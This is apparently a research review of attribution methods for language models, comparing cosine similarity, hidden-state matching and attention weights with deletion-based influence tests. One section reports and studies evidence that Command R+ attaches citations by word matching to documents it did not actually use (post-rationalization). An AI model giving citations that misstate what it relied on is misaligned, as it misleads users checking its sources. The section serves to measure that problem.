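One example asks which artist has worked with the rock band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The answer is Steven Wilson, with the album *Grace for Drowning*. To find it, a model has to combine a sentence that lists the bands Wilson has worked with and sentences about the album. Llama-3-8B restated the whole question in its answer, so the words "King Crimson" appear in both the answer and the list of bands.

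Suppose instead that the question had asked only for the album's title. The answer would be "Grace for Drowning", which has nothing in common with a list of bands. Deleting the list could still make the answer much less probable, because the model would lose the connection between King Crimson and Wilson. How much of the question a model repeats in its answer is largely a matter of style, but it can determine whether the first step gets a high cosine similarity score.

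Cosine similarity can miss a reply whose subject is named only in the sentence before it. O'Neill and colleagues show this with a clinical note. A model reads the transcript of a visit and lists three injuries: an ankle abrasion, a wrist laceration and a forehead contusion. The transcript contains the question "And the forehead injury?" and a reply about a bump with a small cut. The reply doesn't mention the forehead, so its embedding contains no information about which part of the body it concerns. The three input chunks with the highest cosine similarity did not include the reply, but attention weights from one layer of Qwen2.5-32B identified it.

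This is a single example that O'Neill and colleagues constructed and call "very simple and contrived". They work for Baseten, which sells attention-based attribution as an alternative to cosine similarity. The demonstration does not include a deletion test, so it shows that attention identified the sentence a human reader would choose, but not that the sentence influenced the note.

Still, sentences like this are common. In the King Crimson example, the two sentences that ContextCite scored highest for Llama-3-70B begin "It was released" and "He has also worked", and neither contains Wilson's name.

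### Would better embeddings help?

The subject is missing because of how the program cuts and embeds the text, and this seems fixable. The simplest solution is to put the question and the reply in one chunk. Another is to run the whole transcript through the embedding model and then average the token vectors in each chunk, so the vector for "It's a bump with a small cut" can contain information from the question about the forehead.

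An embedding of this kind might also help with the two-step question, since it could link the list of bands to Wilson. But the score would still depend only on the texts and the embedding model, so it would be the same whether the model that answered had used the passage or already knew the answer.

The same argument applies to some attention-based scores. O'Neill and colleagues also offer attributions for the output of closed models, which they obtain by running the text through a different model and recording that model's attention. Such scores depend on the texts and on the model that reads them, and the model that wrote the output plays no part. They may be better than cosine similarity at finding the sentence about the forehead, but they measure what a second model attends to when it processes the finished text. (Customers who need scores from the writing model itself can get them if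 that model is open.)

Any stand-in for the writing model, including the small proxy models in AttriBoT, has this limitation. Liu and colleagues dealt with it by comparing the proxies' leave-one-out scores with the large model's. Using cosine similarity as a stand-in for influence would require the same comparison.

### Similarity scores measured against removal

Liu and colleagues made that comparison, with sentence embeddings as one of their baselines. They computed exact leave-one-out scores for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of about 1,000 questions each, then used a statistical outlier test to pick the sources with unusually high scores. They graded each attribution method by mean average precision, which is higher when the method ranks those sources closer to the top.

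No baseline, including sentence similarity, beat AttriBoT on both speed and accuracy, and AttriBoT could take less computing time than the embeddings did. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' paper, the similarity baseline did worse than ContextCite. Both papers show the similarity scores only in plots, without printing the numbers.

Xiao and colleagues tested a baseline that takes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each source and the response. They used five datasets, which differ in what counts as a correct attribution. The table compares the baseline with their own method, TokenShapley, and gives the figures for Llama-3-8B where the results differ by model.

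| Dataset | What counts as correct | Cosine similarity | TokenShapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteSum | The passage that people marked as the origin of a keyword | 53.38% | 92.51% |
| Verifiability-Granular | The passage that people marked as most relevant to a keyword | 70.05% | 82.23% |
| KV Retrieval | The pair that contains the requested value | 57.81% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | The labelled answer in a Wikipedia page | F1 of 0.094 | F1 of 0.417 |
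| CNN/DailyMail | The fall in the response's log-probability after removal | 0.46 | 1.01 |

Only the last row measures influence directly. The models summarised 1,000 news articles, and the experiment tested how much the log-probability of each summary fell when the sentences each method had picked were removed. Removing the sentences most similar to the summary lowered it by 0.46, so the summaries typically kept about 63% of their original probability. Removing the sentences that ContextCite picked, using 64 deletions, lowered it by 1.38 for Llama-3-8B and 1.48 for Mistral-7B, which leaves 23–25%. The sentences ContextCite picked therefore mattered far more to the summaries than the most similar ones did.

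The comparison has weaknesses. ContextCite is fitted to the effects of removing text, so a removal test favours it. Xiao and colleagues report only one figure for cosine similarity but one per model for the other methods, although the fall should depend on which model wrote the summary. They also give no figure for removing random sentences, so it is unclear how much better 0.46 is than chance.

QuoteSum, Verifiability-Granular and Natural Questions test agreement with evidence that people labelled. The labels mark text that supports the answer, and they would be the same even if the model already knew the answer and did not use that text. KV Retrieval also labels supporting text, the key-value pair with the right value, but the values are random, so a model can hardly get one right without using the pair. The evidence and the influential source should therefore nearly always coincide in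 that dataset, yet cosine similarity still missed the pair in about two of every five examples.

The low figures for support are more surprising, since similarity ought to be good at detecting support. The design of the baseline may be part of the reason. In QuoteSum, one response can contain several keywords from different passages. If the program embeds the response as a whole, as the description suggests, it assigns every keyword the same top passage, and most of these attributions can't be right. Embedding each clause separately would probably work better. On Natural Questions, fewer than one in ten of the baseline's five top-ranked candidates matched the labelled answer, compared with about one in three for TokenShapley.

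### What similarity is good for

Cosine similarity has practical advantages. It works on any pair of texts, including the output of a closed model or one that no longer exists. The program embeds each chunk once and can reuse the vectors for every statement in the output. When the output copies or closely paraphrases the input, the matching passage should rank near the top. If the input states a fact in two places, both can rank high, whereas leave-one-out may give both a score of zero. A doctor checking a line of a clinical note against the transcript mostly needs to find where the fact appears, and the model's reasons for writing the line matter less.

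Cosine similarity is a rough test even of support. It is symmetric, so swapping the two texts doesn't change the score, but one text can support another without the reverse being true. "Rackers kicked field goals from 21, 25 and 27 yards" supports "Rackers kicked a field goal from 21 yards", but the second sentence does not support the first. A sentence and its negation also tend to get similar vectors because they share a topic and most of their words. Worledge and colleagues describe a common alternative, textual entailment, in which a person or a specially trained model judges whether the output follows logically from the source.

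Mochizuki and colleagues justify their preference for similarity by citing an evaluation in which similarity-based methods were more precise than entailment-based ones at checking summaries against long documents. That evaluation supports using similarity to check whether an answer agrees with a page, but not to infer that the page influenced the answer.

A program can also use similarity as a first filter, keeping the most similar chunks and running deletions only on those. Worledge and colleagues describe a similar approach for training data, in which a word-matching score called TF-IDF reduces a huge collection to a manageable number of texts before a method that needs more computation estimates their influence. Filtering saves a lot of computation, but later steps cannot recover the sources it removes. Planted instructions and passages needed for the first step of a two-step question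 are among the sources most likely to be removed.

Repeated sampling can test influence even when a closed model returns only text, although O'Neill and colleagues write that similarity is really the only option in that case. A user can ask the football question 20 times with the fifth sentence and 20 times without it. If "21 yards" comes back 19 times in the first set and twice in the second, the sentence clearly influences the answer. The method is slow and too coarse to detect small effects, and testing every sentence of a long document would be expensive. But it requires only the access every customer has.

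### Citations that support an answer without having caused it

Many systems now attach citations to their answers, and a citation can be accurate even if the cited document played no part in producing the answer. A system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. They call it faithful if, in addition, the model received the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

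Some systems write the answer first and then search for supporting documents. Wallat and colleagues regard the citations from such systems as unfaithful by design, because the search plays no part in producing the answer. Cosine similarity between a finished answer and a set of passages can likewise produce citations only after the answer has been written.

A model that writes its citations along with the answer could in principle do better. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They suspected that it sometimes answers from memory and then looks for a matching document, which they call post-rationalization.

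In the experiment, Command R+ first answered questions from Natural Questions, with five retrieved documents for each, and added citations. The researchers then took a short phrase, typically two to four tokens long, for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin". They appended the phrase to another document, without any context, and had the model answer again. In 63–70% of cases, the new answer contained the same phrase, so they could check which document the model now cited for it.

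| Document that received the phrase | How often Command R+ cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

A bare phrase at the end of a document is not evidence, so these figures suggest that Command R+ often chose citations by matching words in documents on the right topic. Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. This overstates the result, because the 57% is a share of planted phrases, not of citations in ordinary use. A document on the right topic may also have contained some real evidence before the phrase was added. The researchers did not delete the planted phrase to check whether the answer depended on it, so the causal part of the definition remains untested. The experiment covers only one model, from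 2024.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model for the mechanism. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short factual questions, each with either a document that contained the answer or an irrelevant one. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. Just after the answer, the model either opens a citation with a square bracket or ends the sentence with a full stop, and the difference between the scores of these two tokens measures how strongly it leans towards citing.

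They then used activation patching, which copies the internal values at one point of the network from one run into another and measures how the result changes. If the copied values make the model write a bracket instead of a full stop, that point of the network helps determine whether the model cites.

Much of the decision to cite a document depended on whether the same name appeared in the document and in the question. When the document is "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asks about the capital of Uganda, the early layers detect that "Uganda" occurs in both, and later layers use this information. The internal values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. One would expect them to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can be a partly separate process that runs alongside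 answering.

Adjusting these components also changed the model's behaviour. Strengthening them restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening those whose disruption had most reduced citing removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. Both changes had little effect on the answers. This is good evidence that the components control citing, but it comes from one small model, and larger models may cite differently. The patching also used only questions that followed a single template.

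## Why cosine similarity between internal vectors misleads

A model's hidden states depend on its weights and on everything earlier in the prompt. Comparing hidden states from the model that wrote the text therefore takes that model into account, which text similarity does not. Their similarity could in principle be high when the model used a source and low when it did not.

### Matching hidden states

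When a language model answers questions about a document, it often copies phrases from the document and connects them with its own words. Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Peering into the Mind of Language Models* that a model's hidden states record where each copied phrase came from, and they built an attribution method on that idea.

The method puts the document, the question and the finished answer into one prompt, runs the model once, and takes the hidden states from a single layer. It treats an answer token as copied if the cosine similarity between its hidden state and that of at least one document token exceeds a threshold. To find where a copied phrase came from, the method averages the hidden states of the phrase's tokens and finds the document tokens most similar to that average. It then averages the hidden states in short windows around those tokens and picks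 the window with the highest cosine similarity to the phrase.

Phukan and colleagues tested how often this finds the right passage on QuoteSum, which averages 3.4 passages per example, and Verifiability-Granular, which averages 69.

| Method | QuoteSum | Verifiability-Granular |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 75.72% | 68.20% |
| Text embeddings (GTR) | 72.57% | 53.15% |
| GPT-4, asked to name the passage | 90.59% | 62.11% |
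| Hidden states of Mistral-7B | 89.95% | 77.71% |

These are good results for a method that needs one run and no training, but much of what it does is word matching. In the larger models, accuracy was highest at layer 0, where a vector depends only on which token it represents, so matching vectors amounts to looking for the same words. Phukan and colleagues left layer 0 out when they chose the best layer for the table. When the same phrase occurred in several passages, the early layers did worse than a random choice. The middle and late layers did better because their vectors also contain information about the surrounding text.

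Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), who introduce a rival method in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, say that hidden-state matching works mainly for verbatim phrases and is unreliable for paraphrase, reordering and indirect evidence. They do not test this directly. Phukan and colleagues tested paraphrase by having GPT-4 reword the QuoteSum answers, and accuracy fell by only two to four percentage points. However, they had told GPT-4 to keep all names and other entities, and they concluded that the reworded set was too easy to reveal much. The weakness with paraphrase is therefore plausible but not well established.

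The case against indirect evidence such as cosine similarity doesn't depend on an experiment. In the King Crimson example, the method doesn't require the hidden states at the album's title to resemble those at the list of bands.

None of these tests measured influence. People wrote the QuoteSum answers and commercial search engines wrote the others, so the models that supplied the hidden states wrote none of them. Nobody deleted passages to test their effect, either. Even when a model writes the answer itself, the similarity of its vectors can differ from influence for four separate reasons.

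### Cosine ignores how much a token adds

A hidden state is a running sum, so a token's influence depends partly on how much it adds. Suppose three tokens add (0.1, 0.1), (6, 3.9) and (3.9, 6), which sum to (10, 10). The small vector points in the same direction as the total, so its cosine similarity with the total is 1, while the two large vectors each have a similarity of 0.98. But removing the small vector shortens the total by only 1%, while removing either large one changes it by about half its length.

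Length matters less for a whole hidden state than for the contributions that add up to it. Because of normalisation, doubling the entire vector hardly affects what the next step calculates. But doubling one token's contribution changes the direction of the sum, which normalisation does not undo.

The dot product keeps length, which cosine similarity discards. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared nineteen similarity measures on nineteen models, and the raw dot product came last. Its rank correlation with the correct labels was 0.082 lower than cosine's. But those labels recorded whether two sentences mean similar things, and length may well be noise for judging that yet essential for measuring influence.

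### A few large dimensions can decide the score

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each of the $d$ entries, or dimensions, of the two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

If one dimension has much larger values than the rest, its term can make up nearly all of the dot product in cosine similarity, whether or not the model uses that dimension to choose the next word.

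Suppose the hidden state that produces the output is (10, 1, 0), and the states of two source tokens are (10, 0, 1) for A and (2, 1, 0) for B. Suppose also that the model uses only the last two dimensions to predict the next token.

| | State | Cosine with the output state | Cosine in the last two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (10, 0, 1) | 0.99 | 0 |
| Token B | (2, 1, 0) | 0.93 | 1 |

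Cosine similarity ranks A above B, although B matches the output state perfectly in the dimensions that matter and A has nothing in common with it there. A's entire score, $10 \times 10/101$, comes from the first dimension.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that real models have such dimensions. They ran Wikipedia text through BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 768 dimensions, and computed the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens in every layer. Random tokens should mostly have little in common, but in the later layers their average similarity was often high, a property known as anisotropy. In the 11th layer of XLNet, the average was 0.98, and a single dimension contributed more than 99% of it. In two older sets of word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every text, no dimension contributed more than about 11%.

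A dimension with a large constant value would raise all similarities equally and leave the ranking of tokens mostly intact. To test whether the largest dimensions do more than this, Timkey and van Schijndel also removed them and checked how well the new similarities predicted the old ones. Removing one dimension out of 768 left similarities that explained only 2.8% of the variation in the originals in XLNet's last layer, and 4.6% in BERT's 11th layer. In GPT-2's last layer, removing three dimensions reduced the figure to 23%. Which tokens count as similar therefore depends on a few dimensions that mostly respond to full stops and to the first position in the text.

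They then measured how much each dimension affects the output by setting one dimension at a time to zero and recording how far the predicted probabilities moved, averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, and in general these dimensions often had more effect than an ordinary one. Parupudi also cites earlier work in which removing outlier dimensions harmed BERT. So large dimensions can affect the output, but their share of the cosine similarity is a poor guide to how much.

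These four models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. Nine of Parupudi's nineteen models, including Qwen2.5-7B, had much of their variance in a few directions. Most of the nine were plain language models, not further trained to compare texts. When Parupudi removed the ten strongest directions from their sentence vectors, cosine's average rank correlation with the similarity labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. This closed 87% of the gap between cosine and the best alternative measure, whereas removing ten random directions closed 10%. Most of the embedding models trained for cosine comparison did not have the problem. Hidden-state matching uses a language model's raw vectors, so it is more exposed to the problem than text-embedding similarity is.

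Timkey and van Schijndel use a simple correction they call standardization, which subtracts each dimension's mean over many tokens and divides the result by that dimension's standard deviation. Similarities between words then agreed better with human judgments in almost every layer. Standardization stops a few dimensions from dominating, but it gives every dimension the same weight, whether or not the model uses it for the output in question.

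### Cosine can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale

Training sometimes leaves the scale of individual dimensions undetermined, and cosine similarity then has no definite value. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for a simple kind of recommender system. Its data is a table $X$ with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. The system learns two matrices $A$ and $B$ so that $XAB^\top$ comes close to $X$. Each row of $XA$ is a user's embedding, each row of $B$ is an item's embedding, and their dot product predicts whether the user will choose the item. One common training objective is

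$$\min_{A,B}\ \lVert X - XAB^\top \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert AB^\top \rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and the second term discourages large values. The matrices $A$ and $B$ appear only as the product $AB^\top$. Now take any diagonal matrix $D$ without zeros on its diagonal, and replace $A$ with $AD$ and $B$ with $BD^{-1}$. The product becomes

$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top = A\,D\,D^{-1}B^\top = AB^\top$$

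so the predictions and the training objective stay the same, but the embeddings do not.

For example, suppose two items have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. Tripling the first coordinate gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine similarity is $8/10 = 0.8$. Dividing the first coordinate by three instead gives −0.8. All three versions make identical recommendations if the users' first coordinates are scaled by the inverse factor. Steck and colleagues found that when embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted choice of $D$ makes the cosine similarity between any two different items exactly 0.

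The result depends on the training objective. If the second term penalises the two matrices separately, as $\lambda(\lVert XA \rVert_F^2 + \lVert B \rVert_F^2)$, the solution can vary only by rotation, which leaves cosine similarity unchanged. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but did not test any.

In a transformer, the same algebra applies exactly to an attention head's value matrix and output projection, because they affect the model only through their product $W_V W_O$. Replacing them with $W_V D$ and $D^{-1} W_O$ leaves every output unchanged but changes the cosine similarity between value vectors. The projected value vectors stay the same because they include both matrices. Hidden states cannot be rescaled as freely, because normalisation divides by the overall size of the vector, so stretching a single coordinate would change the calculation. Arbitrary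 scaling is therefore a serious objection to comparing raw value vectors, but a weaker one to matching hidden states.

### Two states can resemble each other because of a third token

Suppose a name early in a document, token C, sends information to a later token A and to the position that produces the output. Before this, the state at A is (1, 0, 0) and the output state is (0, 1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0. Token C then adds (0, 0, 3) to each, which changes them to (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) and raises their cosine similarity to $9/10 = 0.9$.

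A now has a high score because its state and the output state are correlated through a common cause, but the output position received nothing from A. Without A, the output state would still be (0, 1, 3), and without C it would go back to (0, 1, 0).

C itself may get a low score. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ change C's vector on the way to other positions, so what arrives can point in quite a different direction from C's own hidden state. A token can therefore have a large influence on a state that does not resemble it. Standardising the dimensions or using another similarity measure would not help, because either method still compares two states without changing them. To distinguish A from C, one has to remove each one and see what changes.

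### A defence of deep hidden states

*Finding the Evidence* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026; not the group that developed TokenShapley) argues that similarity between the hidden states of a deep layer does reveal which steps of a model's reasoning support its decisions. During training, a small model writes solutions to mathematics problems, a larger one assesses each token, and the paper's method, DEAR, selects the tokens worth learning from. DEAR first labels as decisions the 20% of tokens where the small model was most uncertain. Among the rest it looks for evidence, meaning intermediate steps that justify a decision. To score a token as evidence, DEAR takes its highest cosine similarity to any decision in the last layer, rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by a factor that grows from 1 to 2 as the two models disagree more about the token.

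Two hidden states can have a cosine similarity near 1 and still lead to different predictions. For example, the states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Suppose the unembedding matrix, which turns the last hidden state into a score for each possible next token, uses the last two numbers as the scores of the only possible tokens, "yes" and "no". The probability of "yes" is then 73% for the first state and 27% for the second. This refutes the argument that two positions with similar last hidden states must have almost the same predictions and therefore share a "predictive state". Even when the predictions do agree, the reason may only be that both positions come just before the same word, as two unrelated steps of a proof could both come before an equals sign.

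They also argue that content takes up far more of the space of hidden states than grammatical role does, and that deep layers mostly represent meaning. For the second claim, they cite studies that recovered information about meaning from hidden states. But a vector can contain information that doesn't determine its cosine similarity to other vectors. In the models that Timkey and van Schijndel examined, full stops and first positions had an outsized effect on similarity in these same deep layers.

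The formula also ignores token order. A token that comes after a decision can count as evidence for it, even though the causal mask prevents that token from influencing the decision. This may be harmless when choosing what to train on, but it means the score does not measure influence.

DEAR improved training, but cosine similarity seems to have contributed little. Selecting the additional tokens only by the disagreement between the two models gave an average accuracy of 19.36% over six mathematics benchmarks, and adding cosine similarity raised it to 20.07%. About two-thirds of that gain came from one competition, AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 1.67% to 4.58%, or from 4 to 11 correct solutions in 240 attempts (eight at each of 30 problems). Xiao, Han and colleagues did not remove any of the supposed evidence to see whether the decision changed, and they acknowledge that intervening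 on individual tokens would give the idea stronger support. For now, their results support similarity as a rough aid for choosing training tokens.

### Tracing outputs to training examples

People also use similarity to trace an output to the training examples behind it, by looking for the examples whose hidden states are closest to the output's. One small training step on an example lowers the loss on a later output by roughly the step size times the dot product of their two gradients. For the unembedding matrix and one predicted token in each text, this dot product equals $(h \cdot h')(e \cdot e')$, where $h$ and $h'$ are the last hidden states for the example and the output, and $e$ and $e'$ are the prediction errors (the predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere). Cosine similarity between the hidden states ignores both their lengths and the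 prediction errors. If the model already predicted the example's token with near certainty, $e$ is close to zero and the step barely changes the loss on the output, however similar the hidden states are. The formula covers only one matrix and one step, so testing the example's actual influence requires retraining the model without it, which is rarely affordable for a large model.

### Cosine as a measure of a layer's importance

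To make models smaller, researchers often use cosine similarity to decide which layers to remove. They compare the vector that enters a layer with the vector that leaves it. If the two point in almost the same direction, the layer seems to do little. Attribution uses a similar inference, but this one is easier to check because researchers can remove the layer and test the model.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, carried out this check. The usual relevance score is one minus the cosine similarity, averaged over tokens:

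$$\text{score}(l) = \text{average of } 1 - \cos\big(x^{(l)}, x^{(l+1)}\big)$$

where $x^{(l)}$ is the vector that enters layer $l$ and $x^{(l+1)}$ is the one that leaves it. The sign is easy to get wrong. When the paper refers to a layer with a low cosine similarity score, it means a layer whose input and output are nearly parallel, so the cosine similarity itself is high.

Their theorem states that for any labelled set of distinct inputs, and any score however close to zero, there is a transformer that classifies every input correctly but gets every one wrong when its lowest-scoring layer is removed. A simplified version of the proof uses three layers and three-entry vectors. The network chooses the correct class if the first entry of the final vector is larger than the second. With 100 as the large number in the construction, the vector changes as follows.

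| Stage | What the layer does | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Layer 1 | Adds 100 to the third entry | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| Layer 2 | Adds 1 to the first entry | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| Layer 3 | Adds 100 times the first entry to itself and takes 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

Without layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to amplify, so the final vector is (0, 1, 0) and the network chooses the wrong class. Layer 2's score is tiny because the third entry, which does not affect the answer, is so large. The example with tokens A and B has the same fault, but here a later layer also amplifies layer 2's output.

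A hand-built network shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. Hinostroza and colleagues tested trained models by removing layers one at a time from OLMo, Mistral and Pythia and measuring the change in accuracy on ten datasets. They excluded the first two and last two layers, which clearly matter. Removing a layer with a higher score tended to reduce accuracy more, but the correlations between score and change in accuracy were only −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo has a very low score, yet removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average.

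The paper also reports that cosine similarity misjudged a layer's relevance in 93.8% of cases. This figure is high partly because a layer counts as misjudged unless its rank among the 28 layers is exactly the same by cosine similarity as by lost accuracy. Placing a layer 11th instead of 12th is an error, and a random ranking would be wrong in about 96% of cases (27 of 28). The 53.6% rate of substantial errors is more informative, although it depends on the threshold for "substantial". The correlations are better evidence, and they indicate that cosine similarity contains only a little information about a layer's importance.

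Cosine scores look nearly the same for every dataset, but the effect of removing a layer can vary widely between tasks. Without its 14th layer, OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems and about 1% on a set of programming tasks. Cosine similarity can miss this difference because it measures only how much a layer changes the direction of its input, without taking the model's output into account.

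Cosine similarity is still a reasonable shortcut for making models smaller. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B, choosing what to remove separately for each of eight tasks. Average accuracy fell from 69.99% to 67.49% when they chose by measured accuracy, and to 59.54% when they chose by cosine similarity. But measuring accuracy took 4.6 hours on average, while using cosine similarity took less than nine minutes. The results of choosing by accuracy also depended heavily on the text used to measure it. When they used general web text and applied the same choice to all tasks, average accuracy fell to 50.23%, whereas choosing by cosine similarity kept it near 60% whatever text they used. After some further training of the smaller models, even removing random layers worked almost as well when a quarter of the model was removed.

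### Cosine distance after an intervention

In 2023, Mohebbi and colleagues introduced Value Zeroing, which also uses cosine, but to measure the effect of a change. It sets a token's value vector to zero and then measures how far a hidden state has moved.

To measure how much token $j$ matters to position $i$ in one layer, the method sets the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head and keeps all the attention weights as they were. It then recalculates the hidden state at $i$ after the whole layer, including the residual connection and the feed-forward step. If $\tilde x_i^{\setminus j}$ is the new state and $\tilde x_i$ the original, the score is

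$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde x_i^{\setminus j},\, \tilde x_i\big)$$

The scores for each position are then divided by their total, so that they add up to 1.

Zeroing value vectors avoids the problem of a common cause. In the example with tokens A and C, zeroing A's value vector leaves the output state unchanged, so A scores 0. Zeroing C's value vector changes the state from (0, 1, 3) to (0, 1, 0), so C scores 0.68. The method also detects the influence of a token whose own state looks nothing like the state it affects.

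However, the score measures a token's effect on the hidden state, not on the answer. Suppose the output state is again (10, 1, 0) and the model uses only the last two dimensions. If one token supplied the 1, zeroing it leaves (10, 0, 0), and the cosine distance is 0.005. If a second token supplied 8 of the 10, zeroing it leaves (2, 1, 0), and the distance is 0.066. The second token scores 13 times as high as the first, even though the first determined the prediction and the second had no effect on it. Measuring the effect on the answer would require running the remaining layers with the altered state and comparing the output probabilities.

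## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

A transformer uses attention weights, but not cosine similarity, to calculate its output, so the weights are a more promising basis for attribution scores. Using them this way assumes that tokens with higher attention weights had more influence on the output. The assumption is only about how tokens rank, so a token with a weight of 0.6 need not account for 60% of the effect. Researchers test it by removing tokens or changing the weights, then checking whether the tokens with the highest weights affect the output most.

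### The dispute of 2019

The argument began with recurrent networks, which predate the transformer. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a hidden state after each. The usual kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory network). A bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions, so its state at each word can depend on the whole text. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these states, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. Each text thus had one set of attention weights, which people often displayed as a heat map over the words.

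Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that heat maps of attention weights are misleading. If the weights explained predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions.

To test the first condition, Jain and Wallace deleted one word at a time and recorded how much the predicted probabilities changed. They also computed gradients, with the attention weights held fixed, to estimate the effect of a small change to each word. They ranked the words by each measure and compared each ranking with the ranking by attention weight. For this they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. The ranges below cover the two predicted classes.

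| Dataset | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradients, LSTM | Gradients, no mixing of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.44 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The leave-one-out column is the most direct test of the claim. A τ of 0.30 means that attention and deletion ranked about 65% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. In the last column, which covers a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, the attention weights agreed with the gradients much better. The disagreement therefore seems to come largely from the LSTM, which mixes information from different words before attention averages them.

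Long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose ranking is mostly noise, and this lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that noise should also have lowered the agreement between leave-one-out and gradients. On nearly every dataset, those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. The attention weights might still identify the few most important words correctly, which τ would not show.

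For the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. One negative film review scored 0.01, where 1 is the most positive, and the highest weight was on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same score. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006. On other datasets too, they could often find different weights that preserved the prediction. The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic. Those predictions probably depended on a few telltale words, and moving weight away from them did change the prediction.

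### Weights that a model could actually produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with deletion and gradients but rejected the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had bypassed the trained part of the network that calculates the weights from the hidden states. They chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce them. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so 179 weights feed into a single score, and unsurprisingly many combinations give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that an explanation need not be the only one, so a second set of weights that gives the same prediction doesn't make the first set meaningless.

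They proposed a stricter test, which trains a whole new model to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. This worked well on IMDB, where the new model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. The two models' weights differed by 0.615 on average, out of a maximum of 0.693. In general, though, the weights could differ less for a given change in the predictions than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same training to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the training did not produce different weights.

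Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each model's weights to a simple network that processes words one at a time. On IMDB, the network's F1 score was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new model's. They took this as evidence that ordinary training produces weights that contain information about which words matter.

That seems right, but it is not evidence that the weights show what influenced a given model. The new model, which did come from training, classified reviews as well as the original while putting its attention weight on positions that were of little use to a word-by-word network. Its hidden states presumably carried information to those positions from elsewhere in the text. Its heat maps would probably have misled anyone who read them as a ranking of influential words.

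Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the datasets were unsuitable for testing whether attention weights explain a prediction, because learning the weights barely improved performance. On news articles, a model with all attention weights fixed at the same value had an F1 score of 0.960, and one with learned weights had 0.964.

### Removing weights one at a time and in groups

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. This tests only whether a weight reflects the importance of the hidden state it multiplies, which is a weaker claim than the one about words. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted the star ratings of reviews. None was a transformer. Some had recurrent layers before attention, some had convolutional layers that mix only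 nearby words, and some had neither.

In a recurrent model that attended to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted topic for about 9% of questions, while removing a random sentence changed it for about 2%. So a high weight indicates importance to some extent. But in 84–90% of cases across four datasets, neither removal changed the prediction, perhaps because several sentences often support the same answer.

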